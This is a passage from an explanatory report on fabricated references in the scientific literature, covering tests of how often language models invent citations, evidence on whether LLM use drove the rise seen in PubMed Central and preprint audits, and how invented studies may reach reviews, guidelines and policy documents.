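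Linardon and colleagues tested whether the rate of invented references varies within mental health research. In June 2025 they asked GPT-4o for six literature reviews, two each on major depressive disorder, binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder (a preoccupation with imagined or minor flaws in one's appearance). Depression has by far the largest literature of the three and body dysmorphic disorder the smallest. For each disorder, they asked for a general overview and a review of digital treatments. More than 100 trials have tested digital treatments for depression, compared with about a dozen for binge eating and fewer for body dysmorphic disorder.

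The team told the model to write as an academic researcher and asked for a review of about 2,000 words with at least 20 citations from peer-reviewed sources, preferably from the last ten years. They started a new session for each review and cleared the chat history so that earlier answers could not affect later ones. They avoided elaborate prompting techniques because they wanted to test what an ordinary researcher might type.

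The team searched Google Scholar for each reference, then for its full author list and full title. If that failed, they repeated the search in Google, Scopus, PubMed and WorldCat. Finally, they looked through the relevant issue of the journal and searched the publisher's website. They counted a reference as real if they found a publication that closely matched its title and authors, even if other details were wrong.

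GPT-4o produced 176 references, and 35 of them (19.9%) were fabricated. The rate varied widely between reviews.

| Disorder | Fabricated in the general review | Fabricated in the review of digital treatments |
|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 1 of 35 (3%) | 3 of 33 (9%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 6 of 36 (17%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 10 of 31 (32%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

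The difference between depression and the other two disorders fits the idea that models recall well-covered subjects better. The effect of a narrower question is less clear. Narrowing the subject to digital treatments raised the rate sharply for binge eating disorder, but the rate was lower for body dysmorphic disorder. In that last review the model gave only 17 references, fewer than requested, and may have made up fewer for that reason.

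Of the 141 real references, 64 contained at least one error. The article concludes that nearly two-thirds of all the references were fabricated or inaccurate, but its own counts give 99 of 176, or 56%.

The Wilson formula used earlier gives a range of 14.7% to 26.4% for the overall fabrication rate. That range is too narrow, because the formula treats the 176 references as independent when they came from six reviews, each of which the model wrote only once. GPT-4o fabricated about a fifth of its references with these prompts, but that is not a general rate for language models, or even for GPT-4o.

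### What a search tool adds

A model with a search tool can query a search engine and receive the results as part of its input. It is then most likely to copy a title from those results, which should prevent most invented references. But the model may answer without searching, or the search may miss the paper. The results may also give the title but no page numbers or DOI, so the model has to supply them from memory.

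Xu and colleagues, however, found that switching on web search had no consistent effect across 13 models. They asked each model for references in 40 research fields, and the share of invalid ones ranged from 14.2% for DeepSeek to 94.9% for Tencent's Hunyuan. But *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) cites a 2024 test by Aljamaan and colleagues in which tools that retrieve documents did much better than chatbots working alone. The benefit may depend more on how reliably a system uses what it finds than on whether it can search.

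Rao and Callison-Burch tested GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash with search switched on. They gave each model the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a BibTeX entry for each one, which stores each part of a reference in a labelled field. The models filled in 83.6% of the fields correctly, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for popular ones, which suggests that the models still relied heavily on memory.

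Every paper in the test existed, and an entry failed if it had even one wrong page number, so the 49% failure rate is not a fabrication rate. The result shows that finding a paper and writing out its reference are separate tasks. When the models revised their entries against records fetched by a conventional program, the share of fully correct entries rose to 78.3%.

*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* reports that systems with search invented 3–13% of the web addresses they cited. An invented address, like a wrong DOI, can accompany a real paper, so this figure doesn't give the share of nonexistent papers either.

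### The newest models

Most of these tests used models that companies have since replaced. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Stanford researchers Queen and Zou (2026) examined how quickly such results go out of date by testing 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026. They fitted a trend to each finding and classed it as expired if no more than a fifth of the original effect remained by September 2026. Twenty-two findings had expired, including the one that chatbots fabricate citations.

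Queen and Zou reused Walters and Wilder's 2023 prompts and found that recent models such as GPT-6.1-Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely fabricated citations, although some other models still did. In a blog post about the study, *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, Turner (2026) describes the leading models' fabrication rates as at or approaching zero.

The near-zero fabrication rates of the newest models are better evidence that they have largely solved this particular problem than the word "expired" is. GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its citations. If the effect is simply the fabrication rate, the finding could expire when that rate fell to a fifth of its original value, or 11%, which would still mean about one reference in nine was made up.

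Whether a model can search affects how to interpret the improvement. Walters and Wilder tested models without search. If a new model achieves the improvement from memory alone, it must either recall far more papers or refrain from giving a reference when it cannot recall one. With search, it could succeed by copying what it finds, so the result would be weaker evidence about its memory and would not apply when search is off.

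The near-zero rates are compatible with Naser's much higher ones because Naser tested small or older models and counted many distorted references to real papers as hallucinated. The subjects also differed, since Walters and Wilder's 42 topics came from many disciplines, while Linardon and colleagues got their worst results on narrow questions with few published studies. Repeating those six reviews with the newest models would be a harder test and closer to how a medical researcher might use them.

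The newest models still make some kinds of false statements. Queen and Zou classed two related faults, errors in specialised subjects and made-up software package names, as weakened but not expired.

### Why published tests lag behind

A search of the medical literature for the current fabrication rate will mostly find results for old models. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, analysed 1,845 publications from 2023 to 2026 that evaluated language models. The newest model in each publication was typically 474 days old when it appeared. Of the 2026 publications for which Gabashvili could identify a successor to the model, 97% came out after that successor.

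Peer review accounts for only part of the delay. Among 545 journal articles with usable dates, the model tested was typically 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. About four in five of the articles published after a successor model's release were also submitted after it. Researchers need time to design a study, collect and check the answers, and write up the results, and some manuscripts have already been rejected elsewhere. The models tested in preprints were newer, but still typically 218 days old.

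Gabashvili found no clear evidence that checking references by hand delays studies before submission. After accounting for other factors, model age did not differ significantly between studies with human and automated assessment. But only 60 of the studies compared clearly relied on human assessors, too few to rule out a sizeable effect.

Linardon and colleagues published faster than most, running their prompts in June 2025 and publishing in November. OpenAI had released GPT-5 in August, but their article still describes GPT-4o as the most recent version of GPT. Turner gives a later example, an April 2026 study in PLOS One that compared doctoral students with GPT-4o and drew conclusions about generative AI in general.

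Old models also dominate the wider biomedical AI literature. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) counted 8,931 mentions of models in these papers, and GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo made up 57% of them. In 42% of the mentions, the model had a confirmed retirement date within two years of the paper's publication. Once a company withdraws a model, other researchers can't rerun the prompts on it to check the published rate.

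## Working out what caused the rise

Topaz and colleagues showed that fabricated references multiplied in PubMed Central, but their analysis "could not determine cause", according to Practical Neurology. Topaz told 林 the same. The team thinks that paper mills, intentional misconduct, careless use of AI tools and changes in journal indexing may have contributed, according to CIDRAP.

The team's main evidence that language models caused the rise is its timing. Language models "became broadly available in late 2022 and 2023", and papers take 100 to 200 days from submission to publication. The team concludes that LLM-assisted papers "would appear in PubMed Central from mid-2024 onward", which is when the monthly rate begins to climb.

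### Counting the publication lag

ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 is too early to fit these dates. A paper submitted that day would have come out between 10 March and 18 June 2023, at least a year before the sharp rise. A paper published on 1 July 2024 would have been submitted between mid-December 2023 and late March 2024. The argument works only if heavy use began around the end of 2023.

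The true lag is probably somewhat longer than 100 to 200 days, because many papers go to more than one journal. In a blog post on publishing delays, Himmelstein notes that some journals give PubMed the date of a resubmission instead of the first submission, which makes the wait look shorter. Wallach, Egilman and colleagues (2018), in *Biomedical journal speed and efficiency*, avoided this problem by asking clinical study authors when they first submitted the manuscript to any journal. Among the 212 who could give dates, the median time to publication was seven months, and the middle half took five to twelve months.

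A paper submitted when ChatGPT was released would have appeared by the end of November 2023 even if it took twelve months to publish. If the survey's figures still held that year, a change in writing habits would have reached print gradually. About half the papers published at the end of June would have been submitted after the release, and about three-quarters of those published at the end of November. Yet the audit's rate stayed near four fabricated references per 10,000 papers all year. The survey was small and dates from early 2017, but publication lags would have to be far longer today to explain the delay between ChatGPT's release and the rise.

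Preprints usually appear within days of submission, so if the publication lag had set the date of the rise, it should have appeared on preprint servers three to seven months before it appeared in journals. Zhao and colleagues instead describe a steep rise from mid-2024 in all four of their collections, three of which are preprint servers. "Mid-2024" is imprecise and the monthly curves are noisy, so preprints could have led by three months without it showing. But journal delays cannot explain why the steep rise in preprints took some 18 months to begin.

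### Estimating LLM use from wording

The argument could still hold if few researchers used language models before the end of 2023, since slow adoption would explain the flat year. One way to test this is to count how often papers use the words that language models favour.

*Delving into ChatGPT usage in academic writing through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2024) compared word frequencies in 14 million PubMed abstracts with the trend before ChatGPT. In the first half of 2024, "delves" appeared 28 times as often as the trend predicted. Almost all the words that surged were style words, whereas earlier surges had involved subject words such as "ebola" and "pandemic".

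To turn such a surge into an estimate, let q be the share of papers that contain a word, h the share that would contain it if people wrote everything, and m the share among papers that a language model helped to write. If β is the proportion of papers with such help, then

q = (1 − β) × h + β × m, so β = (q − h) ÷ (m − h)

Researchers can count q directly and extrapolate h from earlier years, but m is unknown. One way to estimate it is to have a language model rewrite a set of texts and measure m in the rewritten versions. The answer then depends on the model and the prompt, and two teams using this method on the same kind of computer-science abstracts from early 2024 got 35% and 18%.

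Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, avoided the problem by setting m to its highest possible value, 1, which gives the lowest possible β. In December 2025 the word "these" appeared in 50% of abstracts in PubMed Central, against an expected 33%. So at least 25% of the abstracts (0.17 ÷ 0.67) had help from a language model. The team then pooled many such words, so that nearly every assisted text would contain at least one of them. This brought the true m close to 1 and the minimum close to the actual share of assisted abstracts. In simulated data with a known share, the method's estimate was within two percentage points of it.

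The method found signs of LLM use in the full text of 19% of PubMed Central papers from 2023, 52% from 2024 and 77% from 2025. By December 2025 the figure was 89%. The main weakness is the extrapolation of h, because people may have picked up the models' vocabulary or learned to avoid it. However, the 2023 estimate is close to the result of a survey that Holzwarth and colleagues cite, in which 22% of PubMed authors said in July and August 2023 that they had used a language model to write or edit manuscripts.

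LLM-assisted papers were therefore common in print well before mid-2024, so the letter's timing argument fails as stated. Wider use also accounts for only part of the rise. In 2023 the audit found 4 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, and an estimated 19% of papers were LLM-assisted. Even if language models caused all of those fabrications, the rate was about 21 per 10,000 assisted papers (4 ÷ 0.19). The same calculation for late 2025 gives about 58 (51.3 ÷ 0.89). The 2023 share has a standard error of five points, but lowering it by two standard errors, to 9%, raises the 2023 rate only to 44. The comparison is rough because Holzwarth and colleagues kept only papers with the four standard sections of a research article, which excludes many reviews. Still, it suggests that assisted papers contained more fabricated references on average in 2025 than in 2023.

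### What may have changed in 2024

The number of fabricated references that language models add to the literature is a product of three things:

published fabrications = references taken from language models × share invented × share that nobody catches

In laboratory tests, the share of references that language models invented fell between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o and has fallen much further since. If the same happened in everyday use, the total number of fabricated citations could have risen only if authors took many more references from the models or checked them less.

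Zhao and colleagues favour the first possibility. Researchers began using language models to help with writing in early 2023, but tools that search the web and insert citations came later. A model that only polishes sentences has few chances to add a reference, while an assistant that drafts a literature review adds dozens. This would explain why the steepest rise came about 18 months after ChatGPT's release.

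However, search tools built for academic work seem to invent very few citations. Tay ran 100 references through a checking service, 50 from each of two such tools, Consensus and Undermind. The service flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real works with faulty details. Tay explains that such tools first retrieve a set of papers. Ordinary code can then check that every citation in the answer belongs to that set, and make the model try again if one doesn't.

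A sample of 100 references is too small to be conclusive. By the Wilson formula, finding no fabrications among 100 is compatible with a true rate of up to 3.7%, while the Cornell-led estimate for published papers is only 0.27%. But the code check is a good reason to expect a rate near zero. If later tools caused the rise, general-purpose chatbots and assistants that search without such a check are more likely causes than the specialised services.

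Authors may also have changed how they used LLMs. Someone who asked ChatGPT to correct grammar in 2023 may have asked it for whole paragraphs, with sources, a year later. In random 255-word passages from December 2025, Holzwarth and colleagues found signs of LLM use in 68% of those from Discussion sections and 32% of those from Methods. Authors use the Discussion to compare their results with earlier work, so those who have a model draft it will often expect the model to supply references. These word counts cannot separate the effect of new tools from that of changed habits.

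### A baseline from before ChatGPT

The Lancet data begin after ChatGPT's release, so they cannot show whether fabricated references had already been increasing for years or how much their frequency normally varies.

Zhao and colleagues' data start in January 2020, and the share of references that they couldn't match stayed fairly stable until late 2022 in all four collections. This counts against any cause that was already at work before then, such as a slow decline in peer review or steady growth in paper mills, because it would have had to accelerate at about the time language models spread. The computing education papers that Denny and colleagues checked by hand also fit this pattern, with no confirmed fabrication before 2025. At one conference, SIGCSE TS, confirmed cases then rose from three in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026.

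The longer series also helps test whether a change in indexing caused the rise. PubMed Central has begun to include preprints, and a growing share of loosely checked papers could raise the archive's rate of fabricated references even if authors behaved as before. But Zhao and colleagues found the rise in a PubMed Central sample that has no preprints. Preprints are also too few to explain the Lancet result. They made up 1.8% of the papers that Holzwarth and colleagues used, so they would need about 2,600 fabricated references per 10,000 preprints, or roughly one for every four, to produce the whole increase to late 2025.

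PubMed Central may also have added more journals with weak checks, and neither audit rules that out as a partial cause. It cannot be the main cause, because the rate also rose on arXiv and SSRN, which PubMed Central's indexing decisions do not affect.

### Comparing fields, papers and authors

If language models caused the rise, fabricated references should be more common where people use the models more. To test this, Zhao and colleagues used Pangram, a commercial detector, to score 127,182 arXiv abstracts from 0 to 1 for signs of AI writing. They averaged the scores within each subfield and subtracted that subfield's average from before ChatGPT, because human prose resembles AI writing more in some fields than in others.

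Subfields with more estimated LLM use tended to have higher rates of fabricated references (r = 0.441). Squaring the correlation gives 0.19, so differences in LLM use account for about a fifth of the variation between subfields. A second method, based on word frequencies, gave r = 0.363, or 13% of the variation. Both measures contain errors, which tend to weaken a correlation, so the real relationship may be stronger.

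The correlation does not show that LLM use produced the fabricated references. Liang et al. (2025) found more signs of LLM use in crowded research areas, in shorter papers and among authors who post preprints often. People in a crowded field may be in a hurry, which could lead them both to use a chatbot and to neglect their references. Some subfields may also cite more new work that the databases have not yet indexed, which would inflate their apparent fabrication rate.

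The same pattern appears among individual papers, where manuscripts with stronger signs of AI writing had higher rates of fabricated references. This makes differences between fields a less likely explanation, but carelessness could still cause both the AI writing and the fabricated references. The detector also scored only abstracts, which rarely contain references. The comparison becomes less useful as LLM use spreads. If 89% of biomedical papers show signs of it, finding those signs in a paper with a fabricated reference is almost no evidence that an LLM made up the reference.

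Zhao and colleagues also compared researchers whose papers contained unmatched references with those who wrote other papers in the same month and field. They used a statistical model to separate the effect of fabrication from ordinary matching errors. On arXiv, last authors whose papers had fabricated references had published 62.1% fewer papers before 2023 than those in the comparison group. The gap was 73.2% on SSRN but only 27.4% in PubMed Central, perhaps because a biomedical paper's last author is usually a senior researcher. Papers by one author or a small team also had higher rates of fabricated references.

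Both findings are to be expected if authors don't check LLM output. An inexperienced author is less likely to notice that a familiar-looking paper does not exist, and a small team has fewer people to notice it. The findings are mixed evidence for paper mills. By 2025 the gap in output had largely closed, and a little-known author whose output suddenly jumps could be either a productive chatbot user or a mill's customer. But paper mills sell places on the author list and so have a reason to make it long, which makes the higher rate in small teams evidence against mills.

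When Zhao and colleagues could link a name in a fabricated arXiv reference to a real researcher, that person had on average 68.8% more publications than the people named in comparable genuine references. The genuine references in the same papers also favoured prominent authors more than those in similar papers with no unmatched references did. A human forger might choose famous names for fabricated references but would have no need to change the genuine ones, so this suggests that a language model supplied some of both kinds. However, inexperienced authors may cite the best-known people in a field, which would produce part of the same pattern.

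### The cluster of 11 papers

The strongest published evidence of paper-mill activity in the Lancet audit is a group of 11 papers, with 15 fabricated references, that the same two core co-authors published in one surgical journal in 2025. The papers covered subjects as far apart as gene editing and gut microbes. Few researchers could do original work across that range within a year, and a surgical journal is an odd place to publish it.

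Topaz and colleagues call the pattern consistent with a paper mill, and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim. Two authors using a chatbot could produce the same papers without paying anyone. To tell the difference, an investigator would need evidence of a sale, such as an advertisement for a place on the author list, or text and images that match papers by unrelated teams.

The cluster is also tiny, accounting for 0.4% of both the affected papers and the fabricated references. The remaining 2,799 papers probably include other mill papers, but the published accounts give no estimate of how many. Naddaf and Quill also report that it is unclear how much wholly fabricated papers contribute. They quote Chris Graf, research-integrity director at Springer Nature, who says that some authors have documented an innocent origin for the fabricated references, such as a translation tool. More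 often, in his experience, the references reflect broader problems with the content. Graf's team sees cases that somebody has already found suspicious, so bad papers may be overrepresented among them.

The fabricated references are spread thinly over many papers, and Zhao and colleagues argue that this refutes the idea of "a few bad apples". The spread shows that a small number of papers with many fabricated references cannot explain the rise. It is weaker evidence against paper mills as a cause, because suspected mill papers average 1.4 fabricated references each, the same as affected papers in the audit as a whole.

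The concentration of fabricated references at large open-access publishers could reflect either paper mills or language model use. Topaz linked it to mills when he spoke to Retraction Watch, but language model use also appears to be higher at these publishers. Kobak and colleagues estimated that at least 19% of 2024 abstracts at MDPI and 18% at Frontiers, two large open-access publishers, had gone through a language model, compared with 6% at Nature, Science and Cell.

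### Why the causes overlap

Paper mills and language models can both contribute to the same fabricated citation, because a mill can use a language model to write its papers. In that case, the mill is the reason the paper was written, the model generates a fake reference, and the journal publishes the paper because nobody checked the reference. Topaz made a similar point to 林, saying that the causes compound one another and that existing review was never designed to catch this kind of fabrication. Intentional misconduct also overlaps with the other causes, since it depends on what the author knew, not on the tool used.

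It makes little sense to divide the blame into shares. Suppose there were 1,000 fabricated references, of which language models invented 300 for paper mills and 650 for ordinary authors, and people made up the other 50. There would be up to 950 fewer without language models and 300 fewer without mills. If every journal had checked its references, almost none would have been published. These reductions add up to far more than 100%, because most of the references needed several things to go wrong.

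On the evidence so far, language models are very probably the main source of the increase. The rise followed their spread in every collection with earlier data and has been steeper where people use them more, and some authors have traced fabricated references to a chatbot. It is not known how much of that use took place in paper mills, or what caused the delay until mid-2024.

### Data that would separate the explanations

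The easiest test would be to run the Lancet program on PubMed Central papers from 2018 to 2022. If it found about four fabricated references per 10,000 papers in those years too, the 2023 level would be a long-standing background rate, made up of false alarms and references invented by people. A much lower rate would mean that something had already changed by early 2023, before the curve begins.

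Plotting the rate by submission date would be more informative. Many journals print the date they received a manuscript. If new tools or habits caused the rise, papers submitted in the same month should have similar rates whether publication took three months or twelve. If a change in indexing caused it, the rise should follow the publication date instead. As Himmelstein describes, some journals report a resubmission date, which would make the pattern less clear but probably not hide it. Repeating the analysis with only the journals that the archive covered throughout would remove the effect of newly added ones.

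To test whether paper mills contributed to the rise, investigators could take a random sample of the 2,810 affected papers and an equal number of unaffected papers from the same journals and months. They would check both groups for signs of a mill without knowing which papers had fabricated references. The comparison group matters because mills also sell papers whose references are all genuine.

Neither test would identify the tool that wrote a reference. A draft's version history could show when the reference was added, and chat logs could show what the author had asked for, but authors with the most to hide would be the least likely to share them. An experiment could avoid that problem by randomly assigning volunteers to write a short review with no AI, a chatbot without search, a chatbot with search or a specialised academic tool. Researchers would count the fabricated references that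 remained after the volunteers' own checks. People probably check their references more carefully than usual when they know someone will inspect them, so the volunteers would have to believe that the study was about something else.

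## Tracing fabricated references into reviews and clinical guidelines

Doctors rarely base treatment on a single trial. They rely on reviews, which bring many studies together, and on clinical guidelines, in which a professional society or public body recommends how to manage a condition. Topaz and colleagues worry about fabricated references largely because their audit found that reviews were affected more often than other papers, and guidelines draw on reviews. But there are two very different kinds of review, and an invented study gets into one far more easily than the other.

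### From a single study to a guideline

The chain starts with a single study, such as Lindqvist and Moreau's imaginary trial of melatonin in night-shift nurses. Peer reviewers judge its methods and results but rarely look up its references. An invented reference in the introduction suggests the authors were careless, but it doesn't change what they measured.

In a narrative review, an expert picks papers on a subject and summarises them. The expert doesn't have to justify the choice or show that anybody read each paper. Peer reviewers get the summary and a long reference list. A narrative review has no measurements of its own, so its claims are only as reliable as the papers it cites.

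The team conducting a systematic review writes down its method in advance. It searches several databases, screens the results against fixed criteria, obtains the full text of each study that might qualify, and copies the study's figures into a form. Usually two people do this separately and compare their answers. Many teams then use a meta-analysis to combine the figures from all the studies into one estimate.

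A guideline panel sets out clinical questions, finds or commissions systematic reviews that answer them, rates how certain the evidence is, and agrees on recommendations. Panels generally rely on the reviewers' figures without rechecking every trial. They may cite almost any source, including narrative reviews, for background or for questions with little evidence.

Topaz described the chain differently to 林, saying that systematic reviews build on review articles and guidelines build on systematic reviews. Guidelines do build on systematic reviews, but systematic reviews take their data from the original studies. They use narrative reviews for background and sometimes to find studies they had missed. A fabricated reference in a narrative review therefore cannot directly affect the figures behind a recommendation, although guideline writers could copy it into their background text, and a doctor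 could believe the review.

According to The Decoder's summary, the team argues that the whole chain of evidence is compromised if a guideline cites a paper with some fabricated sources. This is fair when the cited paper is a narrative review, but it goes too far when the paper is a trial, because the recommendation then depends on the trial's own data.

### What the 57% figure measures

The audit found a rate of 16.7 per 10,000 for review articles and 10.6 per 10,000 for other papers, a difference of 57%. In 林's interview, Topaz describes these as numbers of fabricated references per 10,000 papers, but only as shares of affected papers do they fit the audit's totals. The overall share, 11.37 per 10,000, also fixes the proportion of papers that are reviews:

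proportion of reviews = (11.37 − 10.6) ÷ (16.7 − 10.6) = 0.13, or 13%

About one review in 600 had a fabricated reference, compared with one in 940 among other papers.

On this reading, about 520 of the 2,810 affected papers were reviews, and more than four in five were not. That many reviews is enough to rule out chance, since the difference would lie between about 43% and 73% if sampling error were the only source of uncertainty.

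Topaz gave 林 two reasons for the difference. Reviews have longer reference lists, in which a false reference is easier to miss, and authors use AI most when they have to sort and summarise a large literature. Longer lists alone could explain the difference, because a paper with twice as many references has about twice the chance of containing a bad one, even if its author is no more careless.

The published accounts give the average number of references for all papers, 50.8, but not for reviews alone. Zhao and colleagues' random sample of the same archive has a similar average, 51.3. If 13% of papers are reviews, assuming an average for reviews determines the average for the other papers. The table uses these averages to compare the chance that a reference in a review is fabricated with the chance for a reference in any other paper.

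| References per review (assumed) | References per other paper | Rate per reference in reviews, compared with other papers |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 49 | 30% higher |
| 75 | 47 | About the same |
| 100 | 44 | 31% lower |
| 150 | 36 | 62% lower |

The break-even point is about 75 references per review. Biomedical reviews with 100 or more are common, so the rate per reference in reviews may well be no higher than elsewhere and could be lower. As a rough comparison of reference-list lengths in computer science, the 50 survey papers that İlter re-audited had about 186 references each, while the average arXiv paper in the Cornell-led study had 30.

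The table is calculated as if affected reviews and other affected papers had the same average number of fabricated references, but the accounts don't give those numbers separately. If affected reviews averaged two each, the other affected papers would average 1.3. Reviews with 100 references would then have a slightly higher rate per reference than other papers, rather than a 31% lower one. The calculation also relies on the same proportion of references having a PMID in both groups.

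Topaz's second reason is also plausible, since signs of language model use are more common in the parts of a paper that discuss the literature. But the 57% figure is not evidence for it, because longer reference lists would produce the same gap. The team could settle this quickly by calculating what share of the references it checked in reviews were fabricated.

For a reader who wants to know how likely a particular review is to contain a fabricated reference, the figure that matters is one in 600. That is a minimum, since the audit missed many fabrications.

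The accounts also don't separate narrative reviews from systematic ones. For guidelines that is the more important gap.

### Where a systematic review would stop an invented study

A narrative review might cite the invented paper "Melatonin dose and recovery after consecutive night shifts: a multicentre trial". A team preparing a systematic review of melatonin for shift workers wouldn't find the paper in PubMed, but they may still come across its title, because most teams also check the reference lists of earlier papers. They would then request the full text, find that nobody can supply it, and count it among the reports they couldn't retrieve.

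Even a careless team would have trouble including it. A standard meta-analysis weights each study by its precision:

pooled effect = sum of (effect ÷ standard error²) ÷ sum of (1 ÷ standard error²)

A title provides neither an effect nor a standard error. Somebody, or some program, would have to make them up.

An invented trial could enter a meta-analysis if the review team asks a language model to find the studies and fill in the extraction form, and then doesn't open the papers. Suppose two real trials found that melatonin added 0 and 10 minutes of sleep, each with a standard error of 10 minutes. The pooled effect is 5 minutes, with a 95% interval from −9 to 19, so there is no clear benefit. If the team also includes an invented trial with an effect of 35 minutes and the same standard error, the pooled effect rises to 15 minutes, with an interval from 4 to 26, and melatonin appears to work.

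Flemyng, whose organisation Cochrane publishes systematic reviews, seems to have this kind of shortcut in mind. She told Retraction Watch that full systematic reviews that meet the expected standards are now "paramount", and that letting in "biased, unsystematic AI slop" would be a serious step backwards.

The rest of a systematic review has no such protection. The introduction might say how many people work nights, and the discussion might explain how melatonin acts on the brain. The review team writes these passages as it would in any other paper, and even a team that extracted the data from every trial twice may have taken a background reference from a chatbot.

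This bears on one of Hosseini's objections to the audit, that it didn't distinguish references essential to a paper's conclusions from less important ones. He and David Resnik, an integrity researcher at the US National Institutes of Health, drew that distinction in a March 2026 paper. Essential references are much easier to identify in a systematic review than in most papers, because the review lists its included studies, usually in a table. An audit could count fabricated references inside and outside that list. One inside it would be alarming, because it would mean the review's central procedure had failed.

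### Topaz's statement about systematic reviews

In Columbia Nursing's release, Topaz mentions the article in which 18 of 30 references were fabricated. He says that other papers already cite some of "those citations", and that some have reached systematic reviews that doctors rely on.

It isn't clear what he means by "those citations". They could be the 18 in that article or all 4,046. He may also mean that other researchers cite the affected papers. He told 林 that these papers stay in public databases without a warning and that later papers go on citing them. Citing a real paper that has a false reference in its list is a much smaller problem than citing a paper that doesn't exist.

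A commenter on the Retraction Watch report noticed that the letter cites one of the affected articles, which nobody had cited before. The commenter doesn't give the article's title, but it is plausibly the one with 18 fabricated references, since the letter discusses that one at length. If so, those references can't have spread through papers that cite the article, and anyone else who used them either copied them without credit or got them from a similar chatbot.

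The statement is very likely true if it means only that some systematic reviews cite a fabricated reference. If about 520 of the affected papers were reviews, a few of those were probably systematic reviews. The statement could also mean that a systematic review counted a nonexistent study as evidence, which would be more alarming. The release gives no support for that reading, because it names no review and gives no count.

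Topaz went further in an interview with MedPage Today, which a blog reposted as *Tip of the Iceberg* (2026). He said his team was doing further analysis and finding fabricated citations in systematic reviews and clinical guidelines. He called this "the most alarming piece" and described a clinician who looks up the articles behind a guideline and finds that they "lead to nowhere". Again he named no guideline. The claim deserves to be taken seriously because his team has a working detector, but the work is unpublished. To assess the claim, other researchers would need the title of the guideline, the fabricated reference and the sentence it supports.

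### How an invented paper spreads

An invented paper can spread when its reference is copied from one list to another. Zhao and colleagues point out that authors and automated tools routinely build on the reference lists of earlier papers. A researcher who needs support for a familiar claim finds a recent review that makes it and copies the reference. Copying of this kind kept the fictional Dr. Uplavici in the literature for fifty years, long before software could have been responsible.

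Later authors who copy a reference to an invented paper can't discover the problem by reading the paper, because there is nothing to read. When a real paper is cited for something it doesn't say, a reader will eventually open it and object. Someone who tries to open an invented paper may assume that the library lacks a subscription or that the journal's website is broken, and cite it anyway.

Google Scholar offers another route, which can mislead even an author who does check. The steps are simple:

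1. A journal publishes a paper with a fabricated reference.
2. Google Scholar reads the reference list, fails to find the work, and creates an entry for it from the reference alone.
3. Another author searches for the title and finds an entry with authors, a journal, a year and one citation.
4. The author takes the entry as proof that the paper exists and cites it, so the count rises to two.

The entry's "citation" label should warn anyone who knows what it means, but many people don't. The entry also looks more respectable as its citation count grows, although the new citations add no evidence that the paper exists.

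Zhao and colleagues describe these entries as part of the infrastructure that researchers treat as ground truth, and warn that they may become harder to detect as they accumulate. Their own program accepts an entry once three papers have cited it, so their count excludes fabricated references that have spread that far.

Several citations to the same invented entry don't prove that anybody copied it. Two authors could ask similar chatbots the same question and get the same invented title. In Naser's test, a few of the titles that three or more models produced matched no real work. Copying is the better explanation if two reference lists share the title, the same impossible page numbers and the same dead DOI, and the later paper cites the earlier one. Nobody seems to have published a count of such cases.

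Both Topaz and Zhao and colleagues also worry that new language models will learn fabricated references from published papers and repeat them. This seems less likely to be a major route for now, because models reliably reproduce a reference when it appears thousands of times in their training data, and even a widely cited invented paper appears in only a few dozen reference lists.

False references can also reach a hospital without passing through a guideline. Retraction Watch's *Librarian finds preposterous number of fake references* (2026) describes a Springer Nature article on managing bowel surgery (not the one on urinary diversion), in which a hospital librarian found that 12 of the 14 references did not exist. Part of her job is to search the literature that clinicians base their practice on. She said she expected such things on the wider internet, "but not in reputable scientific journals".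 A surgeon who asks for the latest evidence on a narrow question may receive two or three articles, and could act on one like this without a guideline panel having assessed it.

### Guidelines and policy documents

No source has publicly identified a clinical guideline that cites a nonexistent study. The Decoder's headline says that hallucinated citations are creeping into "papers that shape clinical guidelines", but the article describes the audit's finding about reviews and gives no example of a guideline.

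Some clinical guidelines very likely contain fabricated references. Suppose the world's medical societies publish 1,000 guidelines a year with 100 references each. At the audit's late-2025 rate of 0.013%, about 13 of those 100,000 references would be fabricated. At the Cornell-led study's rate of 0.27% for PubMed Central, about 270 would be. The real number is probably smaller, because guideline groups are usually large and experienced, and Zhao and colleagues found lower rates in larger teams. Most of the fabricated references would be in background text, where they do the least damage.

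The documented cases involve policy documents. The best known is a May 2025 US government report on children's health, the first from the "Make America Healthy Again" commission under Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. Techdirt's *RFK Jr.’s MAHA Report Cites Studies That Don’t Seem To Exist* (2025) describes how the report cites apparently nonexistent studies and misreads real ones. The report was meant to shape federal policy. It is not a clinical guideline, because it doesn't tell doctors how to treat patients, and it didn't go through the process described above.

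Similar cases have followed. Retraction Watch reported in late 2025 that a World Bank paper on obesity trends had at least 14 fake references. *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) collects five cases in which AI-generated text or citations embarrassed governments. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* (2026) reports that a US court ruled against Kennedy's department in September 2026 over fake and misinterpreted studies in its calls for grant applications. Such documents can affect health through budgets and laws, but we can infer little from them about guideline panels, which work differently.

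Better evidence about guidelines comes from papers that exist but are unsound. Retraction Watch's *Paper mill studies get cited by clinical guidelines, policy docs and more* (2026) reports an analysis, posted on 31 August 2026, of nearly 2,000 papers with at least one author who claimed to belong to the Pharmakon Neuroscience Network. It found that patents, clinical guidelines and policy documents frequently cite these papers. Papers with this affiliation had been appearing since 2019, and in 2022 Retraction Watch exposed the supposed network of scientists as a scheme for selling authorship. *Beyond Retractions* (2026), a case study of the same network, describes authors who cited one another and acknowledged a fake funder, and concludes that retractions have only partly repaired the damage.

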